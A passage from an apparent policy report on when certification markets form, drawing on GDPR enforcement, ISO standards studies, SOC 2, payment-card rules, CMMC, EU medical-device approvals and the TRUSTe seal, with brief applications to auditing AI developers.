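Some people used their new rights. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) compares countries covered by the GDPR with others, using records from a company that tracked visitors across many online travel sites. The company saw 12.5 percent fewer consumers after the law took effect, which suggests that a fair number had refused tracking. It could track the remaining consumers for longer, probably because people who used to delete their cookies, and so kept appearing as new visitors, were now opting out instead.

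In its 2024 report, the European Commission counted more than 6,680 GDPR fines worth about €4.2 billion and over 20,000 investigations that authorities had begun on their own initiative. The authorities were receiving more than 100,000 complaints a year, and 72 percent of people surveyed had heard of the law. The Commission credits enforcement with making private companies take data protection seriously. It proposed the law, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the fines and complaints are real.

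Fines have changed at least one common cookie banner design. In January 2022 CNIL, France's data protection regulator, announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because refusing cookies on their sites took more clicks than accepting them. Google introduced a "reject all" button in Europe that spring. CNIL acted under France's cookie rules, which rely on the GDPR's definition of consent. It could check for the fault by visiting the sites and had the power to fine the companies, so the result didn't depend on whether Google's customers wanted an audit.

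Enforcement has been uneven. Ireland and Luxembourg, where several large technology companies have their European headquarters, imposed about 84 percent of all fines by value in the Commission's count. Only five national authorities thought they had enough staff. Regulators will never inspect most companies, but the threat of a fine was enough to make companies spend money on compliance, and the compliance industry grew. For most of these companies, no outsider checked the compliance work.

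### Changes to the duties in 2025 and 2026

The EU is moving to reduce some of this work. In 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing the duty to keep records in its Omnibus IV package. The European Parliament voted for the change in November 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026). European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) notes that the package still needed formal adoption by the Council, which represents the member states.

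The exemption would extend to companies with fewer than 1,000 employees and, according to Agence Europe's *New wave of EU simplifications for small mid-cap companies approved*, less than €200 million in turnover or €172 million in assets. They would have to keep records only for processing likely to create a high risk. The existing exemption helps few businesses because even a small company must keep records of regular processing, such as payroll. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Proposed changes to the GDPR under Omnibus IV* cautions that exempt companies may still need to carry out impact assessments.

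A company that keeps no records may find it harder to notice when its processing is risky. In 2024 the Commission called records a useful way for small companies to take stock of what they do with data, but less than a year later it proposed the wider exemption.

A second package, the Digital Omnibus of November 2025, goes further. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission presented it as saving businesses €5 billion by 2029. As proposed, it would require companies to report a data breach to the regulator only when the risk to people is high, and would give them 96 hours instead of 72. It would also let people set their cookie preferences once in their browser, and websites would have to respect them. Firms that sell consent banners could lose a good deal of business as a result.

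The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). One of the main points is to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). They also want fewer cookie banners, though Rudl (2026) suggests in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that they want only a limited reduction. Parliament must also agree, and its political groups were still far apart in early October (Stroebele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026).

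## ISO standards: certification driven by buyers

No major economy has ever required companies in general to hold an ISO certificate, yet more than 1.4 million certificates for ISO 9001, the quality standard, were valid in 2024. The demand usually comes from customers, so these certificates are the best evidence of what purchasing departments can achieve with little legal compulsion, and of how much the results are worth.

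### From defence contracts to a world standard

An army that buys thousands of complicated parts can't find every defect by inspecting them on delivery. Military buyers therefore began to set rules for how suppliers controlled their own work. The US Department of Defense issued such a specification in 1959, and NATO followed in the 1960s. *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, 2002) traces the first push for ISO certification to the defence, energy and telecommunications equipment industries, where governments were customers, producers or both.

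In 1979 BSI published BS 5750, which applied the same approach to industry in general. ISO used it as the starting point for its 9000 series, published in 1987. By then British companies already held about 6,000 BS 5750 certificates, so the new international standard began with certifiers in operation and customers who understood certification. The British government supported BSI's efforts to promote certification abroad. At first a company could certify to ISO 9001, 9002 or 9003, depending on how much of the design and production it did itself. ISO merged the three into ISO 9001 in 2000.

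The European Community then adopted ISO 9000 as part of its common system for conformity assessment. It wanted a single market by 1992, which meant that each member state had to trust product approvals from the others. For some regulated products, such as medical devices, manufacturers could meet part of their legal duty by having an outside body approve their quality system. The law thus created some of the early demand in Europe, but certification soon spread to software firms, schools and hospitals that those rules didn't cover.

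In September 1993, British companies held 28,096 of the world's 46,571 ISO certificates, or 60 percent. By December 1998 the total had reached 271,847 and Britain's share had fallen to 22 percent. The number had grown from 2,059 to 24,987 in the United States and from 35 to 8,245 in China. North America still held only 12 percent of certificates at the end of 2000, compared with Europe's 54 percent, according to ISHN's *U.S. interest lags in ISO standards*.

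### How trade carried it abroad

*Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* (Corbett, 2006) describes the usual explanation for this spread. European firms got certified first, then required the same of their suppliers, including foreign ones. Once a country's exporters had certificates, other firms there adopted the standard too, even if they sold nothing to Europe.

Plenty of evidence shows that large buyers made such demands. In a 1991 survey cited by Guler and colleagues, more than half of large firms in the Netherlands, Germany, Greece, Spain and Switzerland required certified supplies. In the mid-1990s several US government bodies, including the Department of Defense and NASA, decided to accept ISO certification from their suppliers.

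Guler and colleagues tested the trade explanation on 85 countries between 1993 and 1998. If buyers spread certification, a country should gain certificates faster when its main trading partners already have many. They measured each country's exposure in this way:

exposure of country i = sum over all partners j of (certificates in j the year before) × (j's share of i's trade)²

Squaring the share gives extra weight to the most important partners. Suppose a country does half its trade with a partner that has 10,000 certificates and half with one that has 2,000. Its exposure is 0.25 × 10,000 plus 0.25 × 2,000, or 3,000. If it traded only with the first partner, its exposure would be 10,000.

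The analysis controlled for each country's workforce size and income, the worldwide upward trend, and lasting differences between countries. A 10 percent rise in trade exposure was associated with about 7 percent more certificates. Countries also had more certificates when foreign multinationals had invested more there and when their governments spent more. The government spending result is less certain because it lost statistical significance when Guler and colleagues tried a simpler method, though they considered that method unsuited to this kind of data. Trade exposure and foreign investment remained significant under both methods.

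European Union membership made no detectable difference. The single-market rules may still have mattered, because the data begin in 1993, when many European firms had already adopted the standard.

Some companies were probably copying competitors. A country's certificates also increased when countries that traded in similar goods had many, which suggests that exporters feared losing orders to certified rivals. For evidence about individual companies, Guler and colleagues cite Anderson, Daly and Johnson (1999), who compared 514 certified firms in the United States and Canada with 1,965 uncertified ones. Certification was associated with customer requirements, regulation and earlier experience with quality programmes.

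By the late 1990s some multinationals were proposing that suppliers report their own compliance instead of getting outside certificates, while Hewlett-Packard, Motorola and Xerox certified suppliers themselves, using criteria based on ISO's. But a supplier with many customers still had a reason to get an ISO certificate, because customers without such programmes might ask for one.

### The three-year cycle

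A company that wants an ISO 9001 certificate first writes down its quality policy and its procedures for tasks such as reviewing contracts, buying materials and inspecting finished work. After running the system for a while, it hires a certifier, normally an accredited one. In the first audit, the auditor reads the documents to judge whether the company is ready, then visits to interview staff and compare the company's records with its written procedures. The company must correct any serious failure the auditor finds before it can get the certificate.

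The certificate normally lasts three years. The auditor comes back at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the system, and carries out a fuller audit before the certificate expires. If the company passes, the cycle starts again.

ISO 9001 is a management-system standard. A furniture maker that designs cheap chairs to last two years can still qualify, as long as it controls its work well enough to consistently meet its own specification and its customers' requirements.

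Guler and colleagues report that certification took from nine months to more than two years and, in 1996, cost a firm $187,000 on average, ranging from $50,000 to several million. For ISO 14001, the environmental management standard ISO launched in 1996, Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, cite an estimate of $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site for setting up a system and having it audited. They asked about costs at three certified plants, and managers at all three described the paperwork as substantial.

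### How many certificates there are

ISO has published a yearly survey of certificates since the 1990s. ISO asks accredited certifiers how many valid certificates they have at the end of the year (ISO, 2017). The table uses ISO's own figures for 2016 and 2022. The other figures come from the Chartered Quality Institute's *2020 ISO Survey of Management System Standards reveals 17% increase in certifications* and, for the latest year, Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025).

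| Year | ISO 9001 (quality) | ISO 14001 (environment) | ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,106,356 | 346,189 | 33,290 |
| 2018 | 878,664 | 307,059 | 31,910 |
| 2020 | 916,842 | 348,473 | 44,499 |
| 2022 | 1,265,216 | 528,903 | 71,549 |
| 2024 | 1,474,118 | 676,232 | 96,709 |

The 2023 survey, which the table omits, is a reason to treat these numbers with caution. It counted only 837,978 ISO 9001 certificates, a third fewer than in 2022, and the 2024 count was 76 percent higher. Companies are unlikely to have given up more than 400,000 certificates in one year and bought more than 600,000 in the next. The swings probably come from changes in reporting. ISO's *Strong growth in energy and food management system standards* (2015) explains that some certifiers take part in one survey and skip the next, new ones join, and the numbers each one reports vary. A change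 of source may also have contributed, since Global STD credits the 2024 figures to an online database of certificates.

The totals count certificates rather than companies, and a firm with 20 factories might hold one certificate or 20. In 2024, ISO 9001 certificates covered 2.3 million sites and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates covered about 180,000. Breakdowns by industry are incomplete because about 10 percent of certificates typically can't be assigned to a sector, according to Mesopartner. The survey also leaves out certificates from unaccredited certifiers.

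Changes over several years are more believable, especially large ones. Between 2016 and 2024, the count for ISO 9001 rose by a third, while that for ISO/IEC 27001 almost tripled. Information security is the closer parallel for AI because its customers also worry about software they can't inspect. However, most research on the effects of certification covers the two older standards.

### Selection and improvement

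Suppose customers return 2 percent of goods from certified factories and 5 percent from uncertified ones. Certification may have made the certified factories better, which researchers call a treatment effect. Or careful factories, which already had few returns, may have been more likely to get certified, which is selection. Selection can also hide a treatment effect. If customers push their most troublesome suppliers to get certified, the certified group could look mediocre even though every factory in it had improved.

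Buyers may not mind which explanation is right, because a certificate that only identifies suppliers who were already careful still helps them choose one. But a government that wants AI developers to become safer needs to know, because if certification only identified the careful developers, the careless ones would carry on as before.

Early research on ISO 9001 had mixed results. Guler and colleagues cite one study in which certified companies reported better quality and better relations with customers, and others that found no gain in customer satisfaction, operational performance or foreign sales.

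Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, handled selection more carefully. Their sample consisted of nearly 1,000 California companies, some that adopted ISO 9001 and similar ones that didn't. To find the similar companies, they used prior information about each company to estimate its chance of adopting the standard in a given year, then matched adopters with non-adopters that had about the same chance. The average chance in any one year was 0.6 percent, according to their appendix, so there were plenty of non-adopters to choose from.

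The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster than those of the matched firms. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries didn't.

Matching removes only the differences that the researchers could measure, such as size or past growth. A firm whose owner expects a big new order may get certified to win it, and would have grown even without a better quality system. A firm close to failure is unlikely to spend tens of thousands of dollars on an audit. Some of the gap in survival probably comes from such differences. The growth in sales may also be real but have little to do with quality, if the certificate mainly gave companies access to customers who insisted on one. In that case certification helped the supplier, but the customer may have got much the same product. The injury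 figures are the best evidence on safety, and they show a small effect.

### Pollution and compliance with the law

ISO 14001 is a better test for AI safety, because pollution mostly harms people who aren't the plant's customers. Delmas and Toffel (2008) note that firms often adopt this standard, too, because customers have asked for it or might. It requires a company to set environmental goals, assign responsibility for them, train staff, correct problems and commit to obeying environmental law. But a plant with a poor record can get certified, and it can stay certified without showing that its record has improved.

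Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 US plants that were large enough sources of air pollution to fall under strict rules. Only 151 of them had a certificate by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each plant as breaking clean air rules.

Certified plants were out of compliance 11.4 percent of the time and uncertified ones 12.5 percent, a small raw difference of about four days a year. To allow for selection, Potoski and Prakash modelled which plants got certified, based on their size, pollution, past violations, inspections and surroundings, and used that model to adjust the comparison. The adjusted effect was 7.7 percentage points, which they describe as about 25 days a year.

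The adjustment is so large because the model implies that the certified plants would otherwise have broken the rules about 19 percent of the time, which is the figure you get by adding the estimated effect back to their actual record. That is well above the average for other plants. It is possible, since plants with middling records were the most likely to certify, while those that were always or never in compliance were the least likely. But most of the estimated benefit comes from the statistical model and can't be seen by comparing the two groups directly.

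The model also requires a factor that affects whether a plant certifies but doesn't directly affect whether it breaks the rules. Potoski and Prakash used the amount of pollution, reasoning that US law mostly dictates which control equipment a plant must use and how it must report, and seldom limits emissions themselves. Plants that pollute more may have more equipment that can fail, though, so pollution could directly affect compliance. The result held when they dropped the assumption that it doesn't, but the method then depended on an assumption about the statistical distribution of the unmeasured factors. Even if the model is right, the margin of error puts the effect anywhere from about 1 to 14 percentage points. The study also counted any plant certified by the end of 2001, so some may have been certified late in the period when their compliance was measured.

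Potoski and Prakash think outside audits help explain the improvement, because the audits stop members from ignoring the standard. They contrast ISO 14001 with Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme that also asks members to run environmental management systems. Earlier researchers found that Responsible Care hadn't reduced members' pollution. The contrast is suggestive at best, since the ISO 14001 study measured legal compliance and the Responsible Care research measured emissions. In their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, they report that ISO 14001 members also pollute less on average.

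Every plant in the sample faced inspectors and possible fines, so the results don't show that certification could replace regulation, or that it would work as well if the law were weaker. An AI developer with an ISO certificate and no comparable legal duties would be in a different position.

### Who gets certified, and why

*The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions* (King, Lenox and Terlaak, 2005) treats having an environmental management system and getting it certified as separate decisions, a distinction most earlier researchers had skipped. A plant can run such a system without telling anybody. The data covered 7,899 US manufacturing plants between 1995 and 2001, about 7 percent of which eventually got certified.

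To find out which plants had a working system, King and colleagues looked at reports that the plants had to file with the US Environmental Protection Agency. These reports list the changes a plant made to reduce waste and where the ideas came from. They counted a plant as having a system if the ideas came from sources such as internal audits or a formal programme for employee suggestions. The measure isn't perfect, since a plant that had already made all the easy changes might have nothing to report.

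Plants were more likely to get certified if their likely buyers were far away or abroad. Plants that belonged to the same company as a potential buyer, or to an industry where such ties were common, were also more likely to get certified. King and colleagues think that a supplier with close ties to its buyer has less incentive to do well, because it is less afraid of losing the business, so the buyer needs to monitor it more. In each case, buyers learned something from the certificate that they couldn't easily see for themselves.

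Pressure from buyers and pressure from regulators had different effects. Ford, General Motors and Toyota had all announced that they would favour certified suppliers, and plants that sold to carmakers were much more likely than others to get certified, but no more likely to have a working management system. Plants under stricter state regulation were more likely to have a management system, but no more likely to be certified. Potoski and Prakash found that plants with more government inspections were more likely to certify, but they didn't separate getting the certificate from having the system, so part of this link may have reflected regulators' influence on the system.

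A company that buys an AI model is in much the same position as the carmakers, because it can insist on a certificate much more easily than it can see how the developer works.

King and colleagues then compared the plants' pollution. They predicted each plant's toxic waste from its size and industry, then scored the plant by how many standard deviations its actual waste was above or below the prediction. Certified plants did worse than others in their industry by 0.18 standard deviations, although members of the committee behind the standard had told Congress that it would single out the best performers.

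Certified plants were more likely to have a working system, and plants with such systems tended to improve. King and colleagues compared each plant with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between plants, such as better managers or newer machinery. A plant's score improved by 0.08 of a standard deviation in the year after it had a system in place. The estimate for certification itself was 0.06, but it was too uncertain to pass the 1 percent significance test they had chosen for their large sample, though it would come close to passing the more common 5 percent test. King and colleagues warn against reading this result as proof that certification does nothing, because few plants had held a certificate for long.

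Comparing each plant with itself deals with selection better than the methods in the other studies here, but the result could still be misleading if something else changed at the same time. For example, a new manager might have brought in the system and also cut waste in other ways. On this evidence, most of the improvement came from the management system. About 3,300 of the plants reported having one by 1995, the year before ISO 14001 came out, so for them certification mainly gave credit for work they had already done.

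### Certificates without the practice

Some plants certified to ISO 14001 follow the standard in their daily work, while others comply mostly symbolically, and how well a plant carries out the standard affects its environmental performance. A study that averages over all certified plants will therefore understate what the standard can do when a plant follows it closely, and overstate what a certificate guarantees about any particular plant.

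Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied why certified firms in China differed in this way. How far the firms chose to comply depended on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them, what penalties they expected from customers if they fell short, and their own capabilities.

Two suppliers with the same certificate may behave differently because only one has a customer who visits the factory and cancels orders. Buyers got the most from certification when they kept checking suppliers themselves, although they asked for certificates partly to avoid this work. A carmaker has engineers who can recognise bad practice in a supplier's plant, but most companies that buy access to an AI model have nobody who could do the same at the developer.

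## The conditions under which a standard creates a certification market

ISO 9001 certificates became common because customers demanded them, while the GDPR has produced few certificates despite being a detailed law. Economic theory can explain why buyers want certificates and when they learn anything from them. It is less useful for explaining how a certification market starts, so it needs to be checked against other schemes in software, card payments, defence, medicine and online privacy.

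### Hidden quality and the cost of a signal

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) used the example of second-hand cars. The seller knows whether a car is bad and the buyer doesn't, so the buyer offers what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Once they withdraw, the average car on sale is worse, buyers offer less, and owners of the better remaining cars withdraw too. In the extreme case only bad cars are left, even though many buyers would have paid full price for a good one. Akerlof thought that guarantees, brand names and professional licences had developed partly to deal with this problem.

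The same thing can happen with safety. Imagine that half the firms selling a certain AI system are careful and half are careless. Buyers would pay $100,000 for a safe system and $40,000 for an unsafe one, which needs constant supervision. A safe system costs $80,000 to build and an unsafe one $30,000. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer the average, $70,000. Careful firms would lose $10,000 on every sale, so they stop selling. Buyers eventually notice and cut their offer to $40,000, which still leaves careless firms a profit of $10,000 per sale.

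Now a certifier offers a strict audit. Passing costs a careful firm $10,000 and a careless one $75,000, because the careless firm has to repair its product first. If buyers pay $100,000 for a certified system, a careful firm makes $10,000 on each sale. A careless firm would lose $5,000 by getting certified, so it keeps selling uncertified systems for $40,000. Buyers can rely on the certificate because only careful firms find it worth getting.

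In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence argued that employers can treat a degree as evidence of ability if getting one is harder for less able people, even if students learn nothing useful. Likewise, a certificate informs buyers if it costs safe firms sufficiently less than unsafe ones. In the example, the certificate raises the price by $60,000, so it must cost a careless firm more than that. It can't cost a careful firm more than $20,000, or that firm would have no profit left.

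Suppose instead that the auditor only checks whether the firm has a written safety policy, and that passing this check costs any firm $5,000. A careless firm could raise its profit from $10,000 to $65,000 by getting certified, so it does. Both kinds of firm now hold the certificate, so buyers learn nothing from it. The price falls back to $70,000 and the careful firms leave again. The careless firms may keep paying for certificates if purchasing departments refuse to deal with firms that don't have one.

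Charging more for the audit wouldn't help. If the same undemanding audit cost everyone $30,000, a careful firm would lose $10,000 on each sale even at the full price of $100,000, while a careless one would make $40,000. An expensive audit that doesn't distinguish between them drives out the careful firms first. The price of an audit is therefore poor evidence of its value, which depends on whether careless firms fail it or have to change a good deal to pass.

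### Shopping for a lenient certifier

A careless firm can also lower its costs by finding a certifier that will pass it. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses this choice for any "sponsor" who needs an outside opinion to persuade buyers, such as the owner of a patented technology or a company issuing bonds. In the model, the sponsor first chooses among certifiers that differ in how much they sympathise with the sponsor and how much they care about users. The certifier then studies the product and decides whether to endorse it, and users decide whether to adopt it.

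Users in the model know which certifiers are friendly to sponsors and discount their endorsements. A sponsor therefore wants the friendliest certifier that users will still believe. A friendly certifier is enough if the product is obviously attractive, but if users have doubts, the sponsor needs a tougher one or has to offer concessions such as cheaper licences. Lerner and Tirole add that a sponsor with few certifiers to choose from may have to concede more than it would like.

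A firm with a lenient certifier may therefore have a better product than a firm with a strict one. In *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole found this pattern among bodies that set technology standards. The bodies friendlier to sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them and attracted better standards.

That result is hard to apply to safety certificates, because it depends on buyers knowing how strict each certifier is. Technology companies that join a standards body usually know its reputation. A purchasing officer who receives an ISO 9001 certificate sees the same standard whoever did the audit, and probably doesn't know which certifiers are stricter. That favours lenient certifiers, unless accreditors set a strict enough minimum.

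### Five conditions

Signalling theory says when buyers can learn something from a certificate. Whether anyone will sell certificates in large numbers seems to depend on these five conditions:

1. Somebody demands proof. The demand may come from regulators or from the market, where, as CDEI notes, a certificate can help a company stand out from competitors.
2. An auditor can check the standard. Two competent auditors who examine the same company should usually reach the same answer.
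3. Going without the certificate costs something, such as a contract, a fine or the right to sell.
4. There are enough recognised auditors to examine everyone who needs a certificate, at about the time they need it.
5. The certificate brings a benefit, such as entry to a market, less scrutiny from customers, or a legal presumption that the holder has complied with the law.

The penalty for not having a certificate and the benefit of having one are often the same thing, as when a law bans uncertified goods. They can also differ. A large US company would break the law by skipping the Sarbanes-Oxley attestation, but having one gives it little advantage over rivals, since they all have one too.

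None of the five conditions requires a certificate to be informative. The $5,000 check that a company has a written safety policy could meet all of them if enough purchasing departments required it.

### Business software and payment cards

Businesses that buy online software often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report before they sign. In the report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on the controls that protect customers' data, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. The report is an attestation, not a certificate, although sellers often call themselves "SOC 2 certified".

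No general law requires a SOC 2 report. Demand comes from customers who can't inspect every supplier themselves and would otherwise send each one a long questionnaire, so a seller without a report may lose the sale. Accounting firms could supply the reports because they already had licensed staff and rules for attestation, as they did when Sarbanes-Oxley was passed.

The company chooses which of its systems the report covers and designs many of the controls itself. Security is the only required subject; availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing are optional. So customers have to read the report to find out whether it covers the product they are buying. The Cyber AB hinted at this problem in *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026), when it urged the Pentagon to give more recognition to cloud services with Type 2 reports, "with appropriate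 scoping".

Payment-card companies use contracts to enforce a common security standard for anyone who handles card data. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB set up a council in 2006 to maintain the standard. Their contracts hold banks to it, and the banks impose it on shops in turn. A shop that ignores the standard may have to pay penalties or eventually lose the ability to take cards, which few shops could survive.

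The card companies also avoided a shortage of auditors by varying the assessment with the merchant's size. Broadly, a merchant with more than six million transactions a year on one card network needs a full assessment every year, by an approved outside firm or its own specially trained staff. Most smaller merchants assess themselves by questionnaire. Outside assessors therefore concentrate on the companies where a theft would expose the most cards.

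A company can pass a full assessment and still suffer a serious breach. Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor, passed one in 2008, the same year thieves were stealing data on about 130 million cards from its network. Visa later removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies and said it had never found a breached company to have been compliant at the time. This position protects the standard's reputation but does little to help a bank that relied on the assessment.

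### Defence contractors and the missing auditors

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) seemed to have a better start than either. The Pentagon was the customer and could refuse contracts to anyone without a certificate. The standard was a published list of 110 security controls, which contractors holding sensitive information already had to follow.

Contractors had been assessing themselves, often badly. *CMMC is (Not) Cancelled* (Camejo, 2026) cites LOGZONE, a company that settled a government claim for $507,144 in June 2026 after inspectors scored it at −170, on a scale from −203 to 110. The Cyber AB, which accredits CMMC's private assessors, admits that its own self-assessment was less rigorous than the outside assessment that followed. It thinks security staff are reluctant to report faults their bosses may blame on them. The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in outside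 assessment, but its explanation is plausible.

The first phase of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification program for contractors (CMMC) began in November 2025 and required only self-assessment. Under the second phase, due to start on 10 November 2026, new contracts involving sensitive information were to require a certificate from an approved outside firm. About 80,000 companies would eventually need one, according to *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026). In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase before it started, citing the cost to small businesses and a shortage of assessors (War Department, 2026).

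Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*, puts the number of companies that need assessment higher, at more than 100,000, and the number of assessors at about 100. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said "the math just simply doesn't math." Those 100 assessors are firms, though, and in August the Cyber AB counted more than 110 firms employing over 1,100 certified assessors. It also counted about 2,000 certificates issued since early 2025.

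Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren't Ready* (2026) disputes the shortage of assessors. It assumes that half the certified assessors were inactive and that each remaining team could finish two assessments a month. On those assumptions, assessors could have completed 2,487 assessments between November 2025 and June 2026, but contractors used only 1,265. Camejo reports that assessors had backlogs of several months and could charge what they liked. Both firms advise contractors on compliance, and neither gives figures for waiting times.

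Even if Summit 7 is right about those months, the system was far too small for the full requirement. A certificate lasts three years, so 80,000 companies would need about 2,200 assessments a month. The monthly record was 279, in June 2026, and Summit 7 estimated that month's capacity at 405. The requirement would have reached companies gradually, as they bid for new contracts. The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028, which would have required more than five times the capacity Summit 7 estimated for June 2026.

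Most of the cost would have remained even with more assessors. Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026) reports Small Business Administration estimates of about $593,800 per company with outside certification and $388,600 with self-assessment, so roughly two-thirds of the expense would remain without outside certification. Contractors should have been paying much of it for years, since the 110 controls weren't new.

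Large contractors also increased demand beyond what the rule required. The Pentagon had expected 63 percent of contractors to need only a basic self-assessment, but Camejo writes that many large contractors told all their suppliers to get an outside certificate, regardless of what information each supplier would handle. Small firms had little power to refuse. A rule aimed at a minority can spread this way through a whole supply chain, and a government that plans auditor numbers around the legal requirement will underestimate how many it needs.

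Some of this private demand survived the suspension. Byte Back (2026) reports that the Pentagon told its officials to remove the outside assessment requirement from new contracts and, at the next opportunity, from existing ones. But Elbit Systems of America warned suppliers in July that existing requirements might still apply, and told them to check with their buyer before cancelling an assessment. Lockheed Martin lets suppliers skip its cyber risk survey if they meet the relevant CMMC level, by either self-assessment or an outside audit. This exemption rewards suppliers that meet the level without barring those that don't, and a supplier may find it worth having even if the Pentagon never restores the requirement.

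The quality of assessors is a concern as well as their number. DoD OIG (2025), the Pentagon's inspector general, describes 12 requirements that an assessment firm must meet before it can start work. It recommended a quality check to confirm that firms had met all of them, according to *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks*. A government that wants more auditors quickly will be tempted to skip this kind of check.

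The people who trained as assessors took a risk by relying on the government's word. Rule-making had already delayed the programme by three years, and the Cyber AB warned that its assessors couldn't survive another long delay. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the Pentagon's review supported the pause. This isn't surprising, since many of them came from contractors who would have had to pay. By late October the review had produced several short- and medium-term proposals (Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026)). After this episode, firms may well be wary of training AI auditors on the basis of a planned law.

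### Medical devices and the long queue

The EU had a similar shortage but kept its requirement. Manufacturers can't sell most medical devices there, apart from the lowest-risk ones, without a certificate from a "notified body", an organisation that a national government has designated to examine devices. In 2017 the EU adopted stricter rules, which required new certificates for devices already on sale and required notified bodies to qualify again before they could issue any.

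Governments had designated only 18 bodies under the new rules in 2020 and 42 in 2023, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026). Demand grew much faster, and by late 2022 there were more than four pending applications for every completed one, according to BioWorld's *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (2022). More than 17,000 old certificates were due to expire by the end of 2024, but in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines to 2027 or 2028, depending on the device. Citeline's *Latest Numbers Show How MDR And IVDR Certificates Are Growing* said the bodies had long been under pressure to do more assessments than they had the resources for.

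The extra time helped. The total number of certificates rose from 5,727 to 11,292 in 2024 and to 16,453 in 2025, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued*. There were 53 designated bodies when the Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) surveyed them, but that number overstates the choice available because the work is concentrated. Of the 41 bodies in Team-NB's survey, two had issued more than 1,000 certificates each and 33 had issued fewer than 300.

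By the end of 2025 these bodies had received 25,978 applications for ordinary devices but had issued only 13,953 certificates, according to GMP Compliance's *Survey Results from Team Notified Body on the MDR and IVDR*. They aren't responsible for all of the delay. In an earlier survey, a new certificate usually took 13 to 18 months, and the manufacturer had the file for 58 percent of that time, according to GMP Compliance's *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*. By the time of that survey, the bodies had issued 12,177 certificates and rejected 650 applications. About two-thirds of the rejections were for incomplete paperwork or because the device was outside the body's remit, so refusal on safety grounds seems to have been rare, though some manufacturers presumably fixed problems during the process or gave up.

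The wait and the new rules led companies to withdraw devices. RAPS cites a study for the European Commission in which more than half of the EU's device companies had reduced their product ranges because of the complexity. Some of the withdrawn devices may have been poor, but others were probably useful and sold too few units to justify the cost of certification.

Both the EU and the Pentagon created demand for audits before they had enough auditors, and both had to relax their requirements. The EU could postpone its deadlines and leave existing devices on sale under their old certificates. It had required outside approval of most devices since the 1990s, so allowing sales without any certificate wasn't a serious alternative. The Pentagon could go back to self-assessment, which contractors preferred.

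### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong sites

TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites could display to reassure visitors. No law or large customer required it. Sites that visitors would otherwise distrust gain the most from such a seal, because a well-known shop hardly needs one. If the certifier doesn't check applicants carefully, it may certify sites that are worse than average.

Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* found that this had happened, using SiteAdvisor's safety ratings of more than 500,000 popular sites. SiteAdvisor, which rated websites for problems such as spam and unwanted software, marked 5.4 percent of TRUSTe-certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the others (Edelman, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*). The difference persisted after controlling for the sites' popularity and, roughly, their type. Sites with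 a rival seal from BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements, did better.

Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that 12 percent of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something before it got the seal. Those figures, if accurate, don't contradict Edelman's. As with ISO 14001, certified sites could have improved and still been worse than average. The two sides also measured different things. TRUSTe checked how a site handled personal data, so a site could follow its privacy policy faithfully and still offer harmful downloads to visitors who mistook the seal for a sign that the site was safe.

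In 2014 TRUSTe settled a US Federal Trade Commission complaint alleging that it had skipped more than 1,000 promised yearly reviews of certified sites between 2006 and 2013. This counts against the company's account of its rigour. Visitors had no way to notice skipped reviews, and the websites paying for the seal had little reason to complain.

### How the regimes compare

In all the large markets, somebody demands proof of compliance and can make it expensive to go without. Nobody did this for GDPR certification or TRUSTe, which stayed small or sold mainly to those who wanted to offer reassurance. A shortage of auditors has mostly delayed a market's growth, but it can also give opponents of a new requirement a good argument for dropping it, as with CMMC. These schemes are all fairly well known, so the comparison probably leaves out many standards that nobody ever paid to be certified against.

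It is less clear how much checkability matters, because scheme owners can usually make a standard checkable by requiring less. ISO 9001 does this by covering only a company's procedures, which makes a large market possible but leaves buyers to judge for themselves whether the company's products are good.

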